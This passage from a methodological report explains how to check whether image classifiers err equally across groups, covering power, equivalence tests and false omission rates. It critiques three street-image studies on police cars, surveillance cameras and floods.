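| 8 points | 52% | Over 99% |
| 11 points | 79% | Over 99% |

Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,000 flagged images per group. If the classifier flags 1% of images, a simple random sample would need about 100,000 images per group to include that many. Sampling only from the flagged images reduces the labeling to 1,000 images per group, though this doesn't help estimate recall.

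Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many images. Extra images from the larger group help very little when the other group is small. With 1,000 flagged images from group A and 100 from group B, the smallest detectable gap is almost 12 points, slightly larger than with 200 from each.

Statisticians disagree about whether a non-significant result from a high-powered test supports equality. *Statistical significance and its critics* stresses that a test may have had little ability to detect a real effect, which suggests that a more capable test would be more informative. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* argues that a non-significant p-value is not evidence of equality, whatever the power or sample size, and recommends comparing how likely the data are under each hypothesis.

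An example supports the stricter view. Suppose a test with 1,000 flagged images per group has 80% power to detect a 5-point gap, and the measured gap is 3.4 points. The result isn't significant (p = 0.057), but the data are about four times as likely if the true gap is 5 points as if it is zero. If the measured gap had been zero, the data would be about 50 times as likely if the true gap is zero as if it is 5 points. With only 200 images per group, that ratio would be just 2. Halsey cites a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. The size of the measured gap therefore matters as well as the power, and a confidence interval takes both into account.

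### Missed objects among unflagged images

The false omission rate needs its own calculation, because a small difference in it can change the estimated prevalence as much as a far larger difference in precision. If the classifier flags 1% of images, a 5-point difference in precision changes the estimated prevalence by 0.05 percentage points. A 0.05-point difference in the false omission rate has about the same effect, because it applies to the other 99% of images.

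Such differences are hard to detect. If the false omission rate is 0.2% in one group and 0.4% in the other, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 11,700 unflagged images per group.

Annotators may well find no missed objects at all. If the false omission rate is r, the chance of finding none in 500 images is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.6%. *Missing data as data* gives the general shortcut, known as the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. (The Wilson interval in the previous section is wider because it allows for error on both sides.)

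A limit of 0.6% can exceed the prevalence of a rare object. If an object appears in 0.5% of images, there is an 8% chance that a sample of 500 contains none. A broken classifier that never flags anything would then appear to have missed nothing.

The uncertainty is also large enough to hide a substantial disparity. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of images in both groups with a precision of 0.80, and annotators find no missed objects in 500 unflagged images from each group. The true prevalence could be 0.8% in one group and 1.4% in the other, a ratio of about 1.7, even though the study would report no disparity.

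### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the groups differ by a meaningful amount, which the data must then rule out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the data rule out group A's precision being at least 5 points higher than group B's, and the other tests whether they rule out its being at least 5 points lower. If both tests are significant, the researcher can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

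A simpler way to get the same answer is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If it does, the groups are equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

The table applies this to precision near 0.80 with a margin of 5 points.

| Flagged images per group | Measured gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
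|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 points | 0.45 | −3.6 to 9.6 | Unresolved |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 0.43 | −1.1 to 3.1 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.0004 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 2,000 | 8 points | Below 0.0001 | 5.9 to 10.1 | Meaningfully different |

The first two rows have almost the same p-value but lead to different conclusions. With 200 images per group, the test could not establish equivalence even if the measured gap were zero, because the interval would extend 6.6 points on each side of zero.

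Equivalence tests are standard in drug regulation but less common elsewhere. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that most fairness tests use a fixed dataset and test whether the difference between groups is exactly zero. It proposes testing against a tolerance instead.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, used a margin to audit their own company's software. The software reads medical records and recommends whether to approve a treatment for insurance coverage or send the case to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The margin was 5 percentage points for differences in the overall error rate, and they required the 95% interval to fit inside it, which is slightly stricter than using the 90% interval.

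For sex, with 6,505 cases, the interval ran from −1.74 to 0.65 points and the p-value was 0.36. For race, which was recorded in only 920 cases, the interval ran from −4.82 to 3.68 and the p-value was 0.80. The wider interval shows that the evidence about race was much weaker, so the higher p-value does not mean that the software was more equal by race than by sex. After Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the coverage guidelines and other patient characteristics, the intervals for race extended beyond 5 points, and they reported the result as inconclusive.

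### Choosing the margin

The meaning of a passed test depends on the margin. Error rates in the Anterior audit were around 6%, so a test with a 5-point margin could pass even if one group had nearly twice the error rate of another. Selvaraj and colleagues considered 5 points the smallest difference that mattered for their workflow, but that margin would be too wide for many measurements.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest and setting it in advance. Otherwise, a researcher could look at the interval and choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. Tomek and colleagues add that there is no universal rule, so researchers should state their margin prominently and justify it. Their example is drug trials, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body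 lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

For a street-image study, the smallest effect of interest is the smallest disparity that the researcher wants to report. The margin follows from how much of that disparity the classifier could create. If the researcher corrects both groups' counts with the same pooled predictive values, and both groups have the same flagged rate, then:

false difference in prevalence = flagged share × gap in precision + unflagged share × gap in false omission rate

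Suppose the classifier flags 1% of images, prevalence is also about 1%, and the researcher wants to report differences of 0.2 percentage points or more. The researcher decides to let classifier errors account for at most half of this, or 0.1 points. They could divide this allowance by setting a margin of 5 points for precision, which contributes 0.05 points, and a margin of 0.05 points for the false omission rate, which contributes almost the same amount.

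The first margin is practical to test. If true precision is near 0.80 in both groups and equal, about 1,100 flagged images per group give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. If true precision differs by 2 points, which is still inside the margin, the same chance requires about 2,200 per group. Most studies can't practically test the second margin, because with a false omission rate of 0.2% in both groups, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 137,000 unflagged images per group.

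The researcher can label fewer images by testing the false difference in prevalence directly against the 0.1-point limit, since it doesn't matter which of the two gaps causes it. About 3,000 flagged and 37,000 unflagged images per group would then be enough. Drawing more of the sample from images that score just below the threshold could reduce the total further. But a study that checked only a few hundred unflagged images would almost certainly fail the test.

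### Why power calculated from the observed difference adds nothing

Researchers who get a non-significant result sometimes calculate the test's power afterwards, using the difference they observed as if it were the true one. This adds no information, because for a given test, the calculated power depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 gives a calculated power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.32 gives about 17%. Every non-significant result therefore appears to come from a test with less than about 50% power, whether the researcher labeled 200 images or 200,000.

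The useful calculation is the power to detect a gap of a size the researcher chose for other reasons, such as the margin. Selvaraj and colleagues calculated their power to detect a 5-point gap and found it was 0.51 for race and almost 1 for sex.

*KAISEN* illustrates both approaches. It tested a disease-prediction model on artificial patients for 16 diseases, comparing groups defined by 15 characteristics such as income, race and age. For each characteristic, it divided the largest observed gap in error rates by the smallest detectable gap, and called the comparison underpowered if the ratio was below 1, as it was for 12 of the 15. Yet for seven of those 12, including income and housing, the gap was significant in all 16 diseases, so the tests were evidently able to detect it.

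The smallest detectable gap is more informative than a finding of no significant difference. In *KAISEN*, the model's error rates differed by about 11 points between age groups, and the difference wasn't significant for any disease. But the smallest age group contained only about 30 patients with the disease, so the smallest detectable gap was about 33 points. *KAISEN* therefore warns against treating the result as evidence that the model performs equally well at all ages.

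### How well powered recent audits are

Many recent audits examine groups too small to support a conclusion. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) used data from about 50,000 patients to test two models that predict deaths in intensive care. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups for which he could calculate statistical power had adequate power.

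| Type of subgroup | Example | Adequately powered |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | Heart patients | 75.0% |
| Two characteristics | Heart patients aged 80 or over | 31.3% |
| Three characteristics | Male heart patients aged 65 to 79 | 0.0% |

These figures are for detecting a difference in AUC between the two models within a subgroup. They don't transfer directly to a calibration check, which compares errors between groups, though combining characteristics makes the groups smaller there too. No subgroup met Adu Bonsu's full criteria for high priority, but he cautions that this is not evidence that the models agree.

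In *KAISEN*, the median subgroup had 308 test patients, 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500, and the smallest had 30. Each disease affected between 17% and 38% of patients, so a subgroup of 308 would typically contain between 50 and 120 patients with a given disease, and recall is calculated only from those patients. With 100 of them in each of two groups and a recall near 0.80, the smallest detectable gap is about 16 points.

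Some groups are too small to show any significant difference. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, a group with no positive predictions needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. The minimum is much higher for rare errors. If 0.4% of unflagged images from other groups contain a missed object, annotators would have to check about 920 unflagged images from a group and find no missed objects before its false omission rate would be significantly lower.

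Even a large test set can still leave it unclear whether a model passes. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited models that predict outcomes such as income and hospital readmission, using test sets of about 20,000 to 76,000 records. For 17 of 60 pass-or-fail results, the confidence interval included the pass mark, so the data could not establish whether the model passed. Running the same models with less precise arithmetic, as companies often do to save computing power, changed six of those 17 results and none of the other 43.

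Some summary measures can make a small sample look like equality between groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. A group's score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. This avoids penalizing a model for random noise, but the score can be zero either because two groups are equal or because one is tiny. Since a wider interval can only lower the score, anyone using it to check calibration should also report the smallest detectable difference.

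### When a rough check is enough

A small test can still rule out large errors. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* points out that small samples may be enough to detect a difference if it is large. If the measured precision is the same for 200 flagged images from each group, the true gap is probably no more than 8 percentage points. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the disparity the researcher has measured.

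Suppose the classifier flags 1% of images in group A and 2% in group B, and measured precision is 0.80 in both. In an unfavorable case, true precision could be 0.84 in group A and 0.76 in group B. Correctly flagged images would then make up 0.84% of all images in group A and 1.52% in group B, still a ratio of 1.8. Errors in precision can't plausibly explain a disparity this large.

Missed objects could still explain most of the disparity. If annotators find none in 500 unflagged images from each group, group A's false omission rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If group B's rate were zero, the ratio would then fall to 1.06. If they find none in 3,000 images from each group, the upper limit drops to 0.1% and the ratio stays above 1.6. So a few hundred flagged images and a few thousand unflagged ones can be enough to establish that group B sees more of the object, even if the size of the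 disparity remains uncertain.

The researcher also only needs to rule out errors that would exaggerate the disparity. If the claim is that group B sees more police cars, a classifier that misses more of them in group B doesn't undermine the claim, because the true disparity would be larger than the measured one. A one-sided test is therefore enough, and it needs fewer images than a test for equivalence in both directions.

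A rough check is not enough to establish a small disparity or to claim that no disparity exists. If the classifier flags 1% of images in group A and 1.1% in group B, the same 8-point uncertainty in precision could account for the whole difference. If it flags both groups at equal rates, the real rates could still differ by about 10%, not counting any objects the classifier missed.

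## What three street-image studies checked: police cars, surveillance cameras and floods

Researchers in these three studies differed widely in how much they checked before comparing neighborhoods. In their police-car study, Franchi and colleagues used a random sample of images to test whether their classifier was calibrated across groups. Sheng and colleagues had annotators look at every surveillance camera their classifier detected, but used images from only one city to estimate how many cameras it missed. In their later flood study, Franchi and colleagues labeled 1,000 images and assumed that the classifier had the same error rates everywhere in New York.

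| | Police cars | Surveillance cameras | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 24.8 million from New York | 1.6 million from 16 cities | 926,212 from New York on one day |
| Classifier | Trained on 9,449 images | Trained on 5,298 images, mostly from San Francisco | Vision-language model with no extra training |
| Images labeled to measure errors | Two random samples of 20,000 | Held-out images taken near known cameras in San Francisco | 500 flagged and 500 unflagged |
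| Correction | One precision and one false omission rate for all areas | Annotators removed false alarms, then one recall for all areas | One recall and one false positive rate for all areas |
| What must be equal across groups | Predictive values | Recall | Error rates |
| Compared across groups? | Yes | No | No |

### Police cars: from images to disparities

Franchi and colleagues drew their training images from a random tenth of the collection. Annotators first labeled 15,250 images taken within a quarter of a mile of a police station and found police vehicles in 1,088 of them. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, ran it on 450,000 random images from the same tenth, and checked every image that scored above 0.9. The final training set had 4,748 images with police vehicles and 4,701 without.

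The validation and test sets were random samples of 20,000 images each. Police vehicles appeared in 247 validation images and 239 test images, about 1.2% of each set. The researchers used the validation set to choose between versions of the classifier and to set the threshold at 0.77, which gave the best F-score (a single number that combines precision and recall). At this threshold, the classifier flagged 233,596 images, or 0.94% of the collection.

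The researchers then estimated the prevalence in each census block group, an area with a few hundred to a few thousand residents. They used the predictive-value correction, with the same precision and false omission rate everywhere. To get a figure for each racial group, they averaged the block groups' prevalences, weighting each by the share of the racial group's members who live there. For example, if 70% of a racial group's members live where police cars appear in 1% of images and 30% live where they appear in 2%, the group's figure is 1.3%. The weighting keeps neighborhoods that rideshare drivers visit often from counting too much. It also assumes that everyone in a block group is equally likely to see a police car.

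The next table shows some of the results. The figures for race and income cover residential zones only.

| Group or place | Police vehicles relative to the city average |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 1.08 |
| Hispanic residents | 1.08 |
| White residents | 0.95 |
| Asian residents | 0.81 |
| Residents of the lowest-income quarter of areas | 1.19 |
| Residents of the highest-income quarter of areas | 0.91 |
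| Manhattan, the highest borough | 1.62 |
| Staten Island, the lowest borough | 0.51 |
| Gramercy, the highest neighborhood | 4.28 |
| Arden Heights-Rossville, the lowest neighborhood | 0.23 |

The figure for Black residents is about 14% higher than the one for white residents. The gap between the highest and lowest racial groups is 34% in residential zones but 19% across all zones. The same classifier can also give opposite results for income, depending on which streets the researchers include. The richest quarter of areas has the fewest police vehicles in residential zones but the most when commercial districts are included, because police are common in wealthy business areas such as Hudson Yards.

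### What the police-car check found

Franchi and colleagues split the test set into two parts in 14 different ways and compared precision and the false omission rate between the parts each time. Most splits were at the median of a variable, such as an area's share of Black residents. They found no significant difference by race, income or population density, or between Manhattan and the other boroughs. The AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 in every subgroup, and average precision ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, though neither measure can show that predictive values are equal.

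Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT who did not co-author the police-car study, told Mehta (2023), in *The NYPD doesn’t report where it deploys police*, that the team had been "particularly careful" to make sure the errors weren't biased across demographics. The researchers in the other two studies did not compare errors across demographic groups.

The clearest exception was distance from a police station. The false omission rate was higher for images taken near one, so the classifier left more police cars unflagged there. Franchi and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that police cars are more common near stations, which raises the false omission rate even if recall is the same everywhere. The other is that many of the training images came from near stations, so the training set differed from the images the classifier later sorted.

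They tried giving the classifier extra copies of the images it got wrong, but this made its overall performance much worse. They also tried recalibrating its output by distance from the nearest station. This did not significantly change the main results, so they kept the simpler version without it. They also found slight miscalibration by distance from the nearest recent crime, but this result depended on whether "recent" meant within one, three or six hours.

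The researchers argue that miscalibration near stations doesn't threaten their comparisons by race or income, because the classifier was calibrated across those groups. The recalibration result supports this. But if higher prevalence caused the miscalibration near stations, differences in prevalence should also cause some miscalibration between any groups that see different numbers of police cars. If error rates were equal and prevalence differed by 14%, precision would differ by about 2 percentage points, far too little for a test set of this size to detect.

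### How large a difference the police-car check could miss

Franchi and colleagues don't report how large a difference their check could have detected. The calculation below is this report's own and uses their published counts and an assumed precision of 0.80, close to the classifier's average precision of 0.82.

At the overall flagged rate of 0.94%, the classifier would flag about 188 of the 20,000 test images. With a precision of 0.80, about 150 of these would contain a police vehicle. The test set has 239 images with police vehicles, so the classifier would have missed 89. A split down the middle leaves 94 flagged images on each side, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in precision extends this far in each direction:

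1.96 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 94) = 0.11

Even if measured precision had been identical in the two halves, the true values could have differed by 11 percentage points. The true gap would have to be about 16 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The false omission rate would be 89/19,812, or 0.45%, with 9,906 unflagged images on each side:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0045 × 0.9955 / 9,906) = 0.0019

The 0.19-percentage-point gap in the false omission rate affects the estimated prevalence more than the 11-point gap in precision. The precision gap changes the estimate by about 0.11 percentage points, or 9% of the average prevalence of 1.2%. The false omission rate gap changes it by about 0.18 points, or 15%. Since the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 18%.

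The next table repeats the calculation for higher values of precision.

| Assumed precision | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police vehicles missed in the test set | 89 | 70 | 55 |
| Uncertainty in the precision gap | ±11 points | ±9 points | ±4 points |
| Effect on prevalence, relative to the average | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Uncertainty in the false omission rate gap | ±0.19 points | ±0.17 points | ±0.15 points |
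| Effect on prevalence, relative to the average | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Combined effect | 18% | 15% | 13% |

One published result suggests that precision may have been near the top of this range. The predictive-value correction can't give any neighborhood a prevalence below the false omission rate, and its estimate for Arden Heights-Rossville was 0.23 times the city average. If that average was near 1.2%, as in the test set, the false omission rate can't have been much above 0.28%. A rate that low would mean about 55 missed vehicles and a precision of about 0.98. But with any of the three values, the test could still have missed a difference about as large as the 14% gap between Black and white residents.

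Only part of such a difference would carry over to the racial comparison, because both groups live in both halves of the city. If 80% of Black residents and 35% of white residents live in areas with an above-median share of Black residents, 45% of the error would carry over, which is the difference between those two shares. An undetected difference of 13% to 18% between the halves would then produce a false racial gap of about 6% to 8%, roughly half of the reported one.

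The check is much more convincing for the larger disparities. The estimate for Manhattan is more than three times the one for Staten Island, which is too large a gap for errors of this size to explain. The income gap is 31%, but it compares the top and bottom quarters of areas instead of halves. Each quarter would contain only about 47 flagged test images, so the difference that could go undetected rises to between 18% and 25%. Classifier error could account for much of the income gap, but probably not all.

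The published error bars don't include any of this uncertainty. The figure for Black residents, for example, is 1.08 ± 0.01. The researchers calculated the error bars by bootstrapping, and the correction assumes that predictive values are the same in every area. The bars are very narrow because there are millions of images, and they would be just as narrow if that assumption were wrong.

### Which way unequal errors would push the police-car result

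The direction of any bias depends on the kind of error. If the classifier raises more false alarms in Black neighborhoods, precision is lower there and the study overstates the gap. Franchi and colleagues report that early versions of the classifier confused police cars with taxis, buses, white sedans and white SUVs, and that most of the remaining mistakes involved optical illusions or poor light. Streets with more white SUVs could therefore produce more false alarms. If the classifier instead misses more police cars in Black neighborhoods, perhaps because of poor light, the false omission rate is higher there and the study understates the gap.

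If error rates are equal across neighborhoods, the study also understates the gap, because the predictive-value correction then shrinks differences between areas. With the assumed values in the table, the error-rate correction would multiply each difference by 1.3 to 2. The difference between Black and white residents would rise from 13% of the city average to between 17% and 26%.

A smaller bias comes from the choice of labeled images. The researchers calculated precision and the false omission rate on the validation set, which they had also used to choose the classifier and the threshold, so both values are probably slightly too favorable. But they applied the same two values to every group, so the effect on comparisons between groups is tiny. Suppose the validation set gives a precision of 0.82 and a false omission rate of 0.42%, while the true values are 0.78 and 0.46%. For two groups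 with flagged rates of 1.00% and 0.88%, the estimated ratio is 1.086 and the correct ratio is 1.081.

Franchi and colleagues also compared their results with outside data and found, as expected, that police vehicles were more common in areas whose images were closer to crimes or police stations. This is good evidence that the classifier detects real police activity, but the same pattern would probably appear even if the classifier missed somewhat more police cars in some neighborhoods than in others.

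*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) provides more helpful evidence on the racial gap. The researchers tracked nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities through anonymized phone locations. Police spent 0.27% more time in a neighborhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. By this estimate, a neighborhood with 50 points more Black residents would get about 14% more police time. The disparity remained after the researchers controlled for population density, socioeconomic conditions and crime. They didn't use an image classifier, so mistakes about white SUVs or dark streets can't explain the result. The result supports the direction of the New York finding but not its exact size, because time spent in a neighborhood is different from the share of photographs with a police car.

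### Surveillance cameras: false alarms removed, misses assumed equal

Sheng and colleagues estimated the number of surveillance cameras in ten American cities and six in Asia and Europe. They chose 100,000 random points on each city's roads and used one Google Street View image from each point. A camera typically fills only 30 to 50 of an image's more than 400,000 pixels, so it is much harder to spot than a police car.

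Because cameras are rare, the classifier flagged only a few thousand images, and people could check them all. Three annotators independently labeled each one, and the researchers counted only the cameras that passed this check. This removes nearly all false positives, apart from any mistakes by the annotators. With no false positives, the error-rate correction reduces to dividing the count by recall. The researchers also had to allow for streets that their images didn't show:

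number of cameras = verified cameras / (share of roadside covered × recall)

In San Francisco, annotators verified 398 cameras. Each image covered about 24 meters of one side of a street, so 100,000 images covered 2,400 of the city's 6,202 kilometers of roadside, or 39%. With a recall of 0.63, the estimate is 398 / (0.39 × 0.63), or about 1,600 cameras.

The recall figure comes from a list of 2,660 San Francisco cameras compiled by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Sheng and colleagues collected 13,240 street images taken near these cameras, labeled them by hand, and found 977 visible cameras in 861 images. They used 70% of these images for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and kept images of the same place in the same split. A 15% share contains about 147 cameras, and if the recall of 0.63 was measured on that many, its 95% confidence interval is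 about 0.55 to 0.71.

The researchers treated recall as exact when they calculated their standard errors. Their estimate for New York is 10,100 cameras, with a standard error of 400. Uncertainty in recall alone could put the total anywhere from about 9,000 to 11,600. This uncertainty affects the total but not the ratio between two places with the same recall, because the error cancels.

Comparisons are valid only if recall is the same in both places. Sheng and colleagues applied the San Francisco recall figure to all 16 cities, and they acknowledge that measuring recall for each city would require labeled images from each. Precision was higher in Boston and Philadelphia than in San Francisco, which they take as a sign that the classifier works well elsewhere, but precision doesn't measure how many cameras the classifier missed.

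### Whether recall could explain the camera disparity

Sheng and colleagues compared the share of images with a verified camera between neighborhoods with different racial compositions, combining data from the ten American cities. The share was 0.38% in areas where half of the residents belong to a racial or ethnic minority and 0.20% in areas where 10% do, a ratio of 1.9. The true ratio is the same if recall is equal in both kinds of area, but the study did not compare recall by racial composition.

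Unequal recall could explain the whole difference only if the classifier were almost twice as likely to detect a camera in the first kind of area. For example, recall might be 0.83 there and 0.43 in the other, which still averages 0.63. Such a large gap seems unlikely, but a smaller one could exaggerate the disparity. If recall were 0.70 and 0.56, the true ratio would be about 1.5.

Part of the original difference comes from land use, because cameras are more common in commercial, industrial and mixed zones. When Sheng and colleagues adjusted for city and zone in a regression, moving from a 10% to a 50% minority share raised the rate by about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.18 before the adjustment. That increase would take a rate of 0.20% to about 0.33%, a ratio of about 1.65. A recall of 0.78 in areas with the higher minority share and 0.48 in areas with the lower share would be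 enough to produce roughly that ratio, even if cameras were equally common in both.

Recall could plausibly vary because houses in some neighborhoods stand further from the road or behind trees, which makes cameras look smaller or hides them. Sheng and colleagues note that both people and algorithms have difficulty seeing doorbell cameras in street images. If these cameras are more common in mostly white residential areas, the study undercounts cameras there and exaggerates the disparity. If clutter on busy streets hides more cameras in minority neighborhoods, the true disparity is larger than the measured one.

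The researchers could have used the labeled San Francisco images to check roughly whether recall differed between neighborhoods with high and low minority shares. With the 147 cameras split evenly between the two groups, the smallest detectable gap would have been about 22 percentage points. The check could not have confirmed that recall was equal, but it could have detected the 40-point gap needed to explain the original difference. The result would still have applied only to San Francisco, and to cameras like those on the foundation's list.

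A coding error also led the researchers to use the oldest available image from each place instead of the newest, a problem that more labels wouldn't fix. In the American cities, this meant the oldest image taken since 2015. If Google's cars photographed some neighborhoods later than others, part of a difference in camera density between them could reflect the spread of surveillance cameras over time. Sheng and colleagues withdrew their analysis of changes in camera density because of the error, but kept the comparison by race.

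### Floods: three images that carry most of the estimate

Franchi and colleagues used dashcam images from September 29, 2023, when a storm flooded much of New York. They prompted Cambrian, an open-source vision-language model, with the question, "Does this image show more than a foot of standing water?" The output was "yes" for 0.2% of the 926,212 images. They had also tried a prompt about whether the image showed a flooded street, which flagged many more images, with slightly higher recall but much lower precision.

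One researcher then labeled 500 random flagged images and 500 random unflagged ones. Of the flagged images, 329 showed flooding, so precision was 0.658. Of the unflagged images, only three did, so the false omission rate was 0.006. The paper describes missed floods as extremely rare because there was so little flooding in the images. They are rare among unflagged images, but not among images that show a flood. The predictive-value correction makes this clear:

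prevalence = 0.002 × 0.658 + 0.998 × 0.006 = 0.0013 + 0.0060 = 0.0073

About 0.73% of the images show flooding, and the model missed 82% of those. In the whole collection, it flagged about 1,200 flooded images and missed about 5,500. The 5,500 estimate is based on three images that the researcher happened to find, each of which represents about 1,850 others.

The next table shows how much the estimate would change if the researcher had found a few more or fewer.

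| Floods found in 500 unflagged images | Estimated prevalence | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.93% | 0.14 |

The Wilson interval for three in 500 is 0.20% to 1.75%, so the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.3%, which would put recall at 0.39, to about 1.9%, which would put it at 0.07.

Other labels in the same study suggest that the three images weren't due to chance. Franchi and colleagues tested four other classifiers and, for each one, labeled 250 images it had not flagged. The reported false omission rates correspond to 3, 2, 3 and 3 flooded images, or 11 in 1,000. Unless these classifiers flagged a large share of the collection, flooding must have appeared in roughly 1% of all images. Since Cambrian correctly flagged only 0.13% of images, it must have missed most of the flooded images.

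The researchers repeated the check for three other storms, two in New York and one in the San Francisco area, and found no floods in 250 unflagged images from each. By the rule of three, the false omission rate could still have been as high as 1.2%, twice the rate in the main dataset. Precision ranged from 0.143 in the San Francisco area to 0.812 in one of the New York storms. The San Francisco figure may be low only because flooding was less prevalent there.

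### Why constant error rates matter so much for floods

For their estimates by census tract, Franchi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model instead of applying the predictive-value correction directly. The model estimates each tract's prevalence together with a single recall and a single false positive rate for the whole city. It also uses outside information such as elevation, flood sensor readings and residents' complaints, and it assumes that neighboring tracts have similar amounts of flooding. It needs this extra information because the median tract has only 220 images, and a classifier that flags 0.2% of images would flag fewer than one of them on average.

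When recall is this low, even a small difference in recall between areas has a large effect on the measured disparity. Suppose 0.73% of images show flooding in each of two areas, but recall is 0.18 in the first and 0.12 in the second. If the researcher corrects both counts with a recall of 0.18, the second area appears to have only two-thirds as much flooding as the first, a false ratio of 1.5. If recall were 0.80 and 0.74 instead, the same gap of six percentage points would create a false ratio of only 1.08.

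The researchers don't report error rates by area or demographic group, and with three missed floods they couldn't have usefully compared recall. They could have compared precision. With 250 labeled flagged images in each half of the city, the confidence interval for the difference would be about ±8 percentage points. But their model assumes equal error rates, which equal precision wouldn't establish.

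They did test how much the results depend on the number of labels. When they kept labels for only 25 flagged and 25 unflagged images, the tract estimates still correlated at about 0.9 with the original ones. The correlation probably stayed high, even though 25 unflagged images would usually include no floods, because changing one citywide recall raises or lowers the estimates for all tracts together and hardly changes their order. The test is therefore reassuring about which tracts rank highest if recall is the same everywhere, but it can't show whether recall differs between tracts.

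The study's main demographic finding would be affected if the model missed more floods in some neighborhoods than in others. Franchi and colleagues compared their flood estimates with complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency service. Among tracts with the same estimated flood risk, those with more white or Asian residents, fewer Hispanic residents or higher incomes were more likely to have a complaint. The researchers conclude that residents of some neighborhoods report floods less often. But if the model missed more floods in high-income tracts, their estimated risk would be too low, and residents there would seem more likely to report a flood than they really are. If it missed more floods in low-income tracts, the true difference in reporting would be larger than the measured one.

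The researchers got similar results when they repeated this analysis using only whether a person had confirmed at least one flood in each tract. This protects against false alarms but not against unequal recall, because nearly all the confirmed floods came from images the model had flagged. Checking recall would require labeling many more unflagged images. At a false omission rate of 0.6%, a random sample would need about 15,000 unflagged images to include 90 missed floods, roughly as many misses as the police-car test set would contain at a precision of 0.80.

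## Errors in the labels and in group membership

A calibration check compares the classifier's output with labels and treats them as correct. If annotators make more mistakes on one group's images, the check can pass when the classifier is worse for that group, or fail when it isn't. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that label errors in the test data make a fairness audit unreliable. Researchers can also put images or people in the wrong group, which distorts both the check and the measured disparity.

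### Mistakes that annotators and the classifier share

Suppose 2,000 of group A's 100,000 images show a police car, and annotators find them all. In group B, 2,500 of 100,000 images show one, but 500 of these are so dark or cluttered that both the annotators and the classifier miss the car. In each group, the classifier flags 1,600 of the 2,000 images in which annotators found a police car and wrongly flags 196 images without one.

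| | Group A | Group B, using the labels | Group B, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a police car | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Missed by the classifier | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| False omission rate | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.92% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The classifier looks equally good in both groups by every measure. Both corrections give a prevalence of 2% for each group, although group B sees 25% more police cars. More labels from the same annotators would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

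The result is different if the classifier finds cars that annotators overlook. Suppose annotators carelessly miss 500 of group B's 2,500 police cars, and the classifier flags 80% of all 2,500, including 400 of the missed ones. The check counts those 400 as false alarms, so measured precision is 0.73 when the true value is 0.91.

Annotators and classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes because they work from the same photographs. This is even more likely if the same annotators labeled the training images, because the classifier then learns to miss the same things.

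Correcting the labels can also make a gap larger. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines COMPAS data, which may miss some reoffending. It tests whether the racial disparities would disappear if white defendants had really reoffended as often as the data show for Black defendants. In most of the scenarios it considers, the disparities were larger than those observed.

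### What an audit of positive labels leaves behind

To get accurate labels for their police-car study, Franchi and colleagues used images with known answers to disqualify inaccurate annotators, and had a second annotator review the labels. For the validation and test sets, they themselves also checked every image labeled positive. This check removes other vehicles wrongly labeled as police cars, but any police car that the annotators overlooked remains in the data as a negative.

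The test set has 239 images labeled positive. If annotators overlooked 5% of the police cars, about 13 of the 19,761 images labeled negative actually contain one. Suppose the labeled positives are evenly split between areas with high and low shares of Black residents, but all 13 overlooked cars are in the areas with high shares. True prevalence in those areas would then be about 11% higher than the labeled prevalence. Rechecking 2,000 random negatives would find only about one of the 13.

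If precision is 0.80, the classifier produced about 38 apparent false positives on the test set. A researcher could quickly check whether any of them are real police cars that the annotators missed. This check would not find cars that the classifier also missed.

The number of overlooked cars may well be small, because New York police vehicles have distinctive markings that make them easy to label. Annotators often confused officers on foot with construction workers, cyclists in reflective vests and people in dark clothing, so Franchi and colleagues dropped that part of the study. The rate of such mistakes would probably vary between neighborhoods, for example with the amount of construction.

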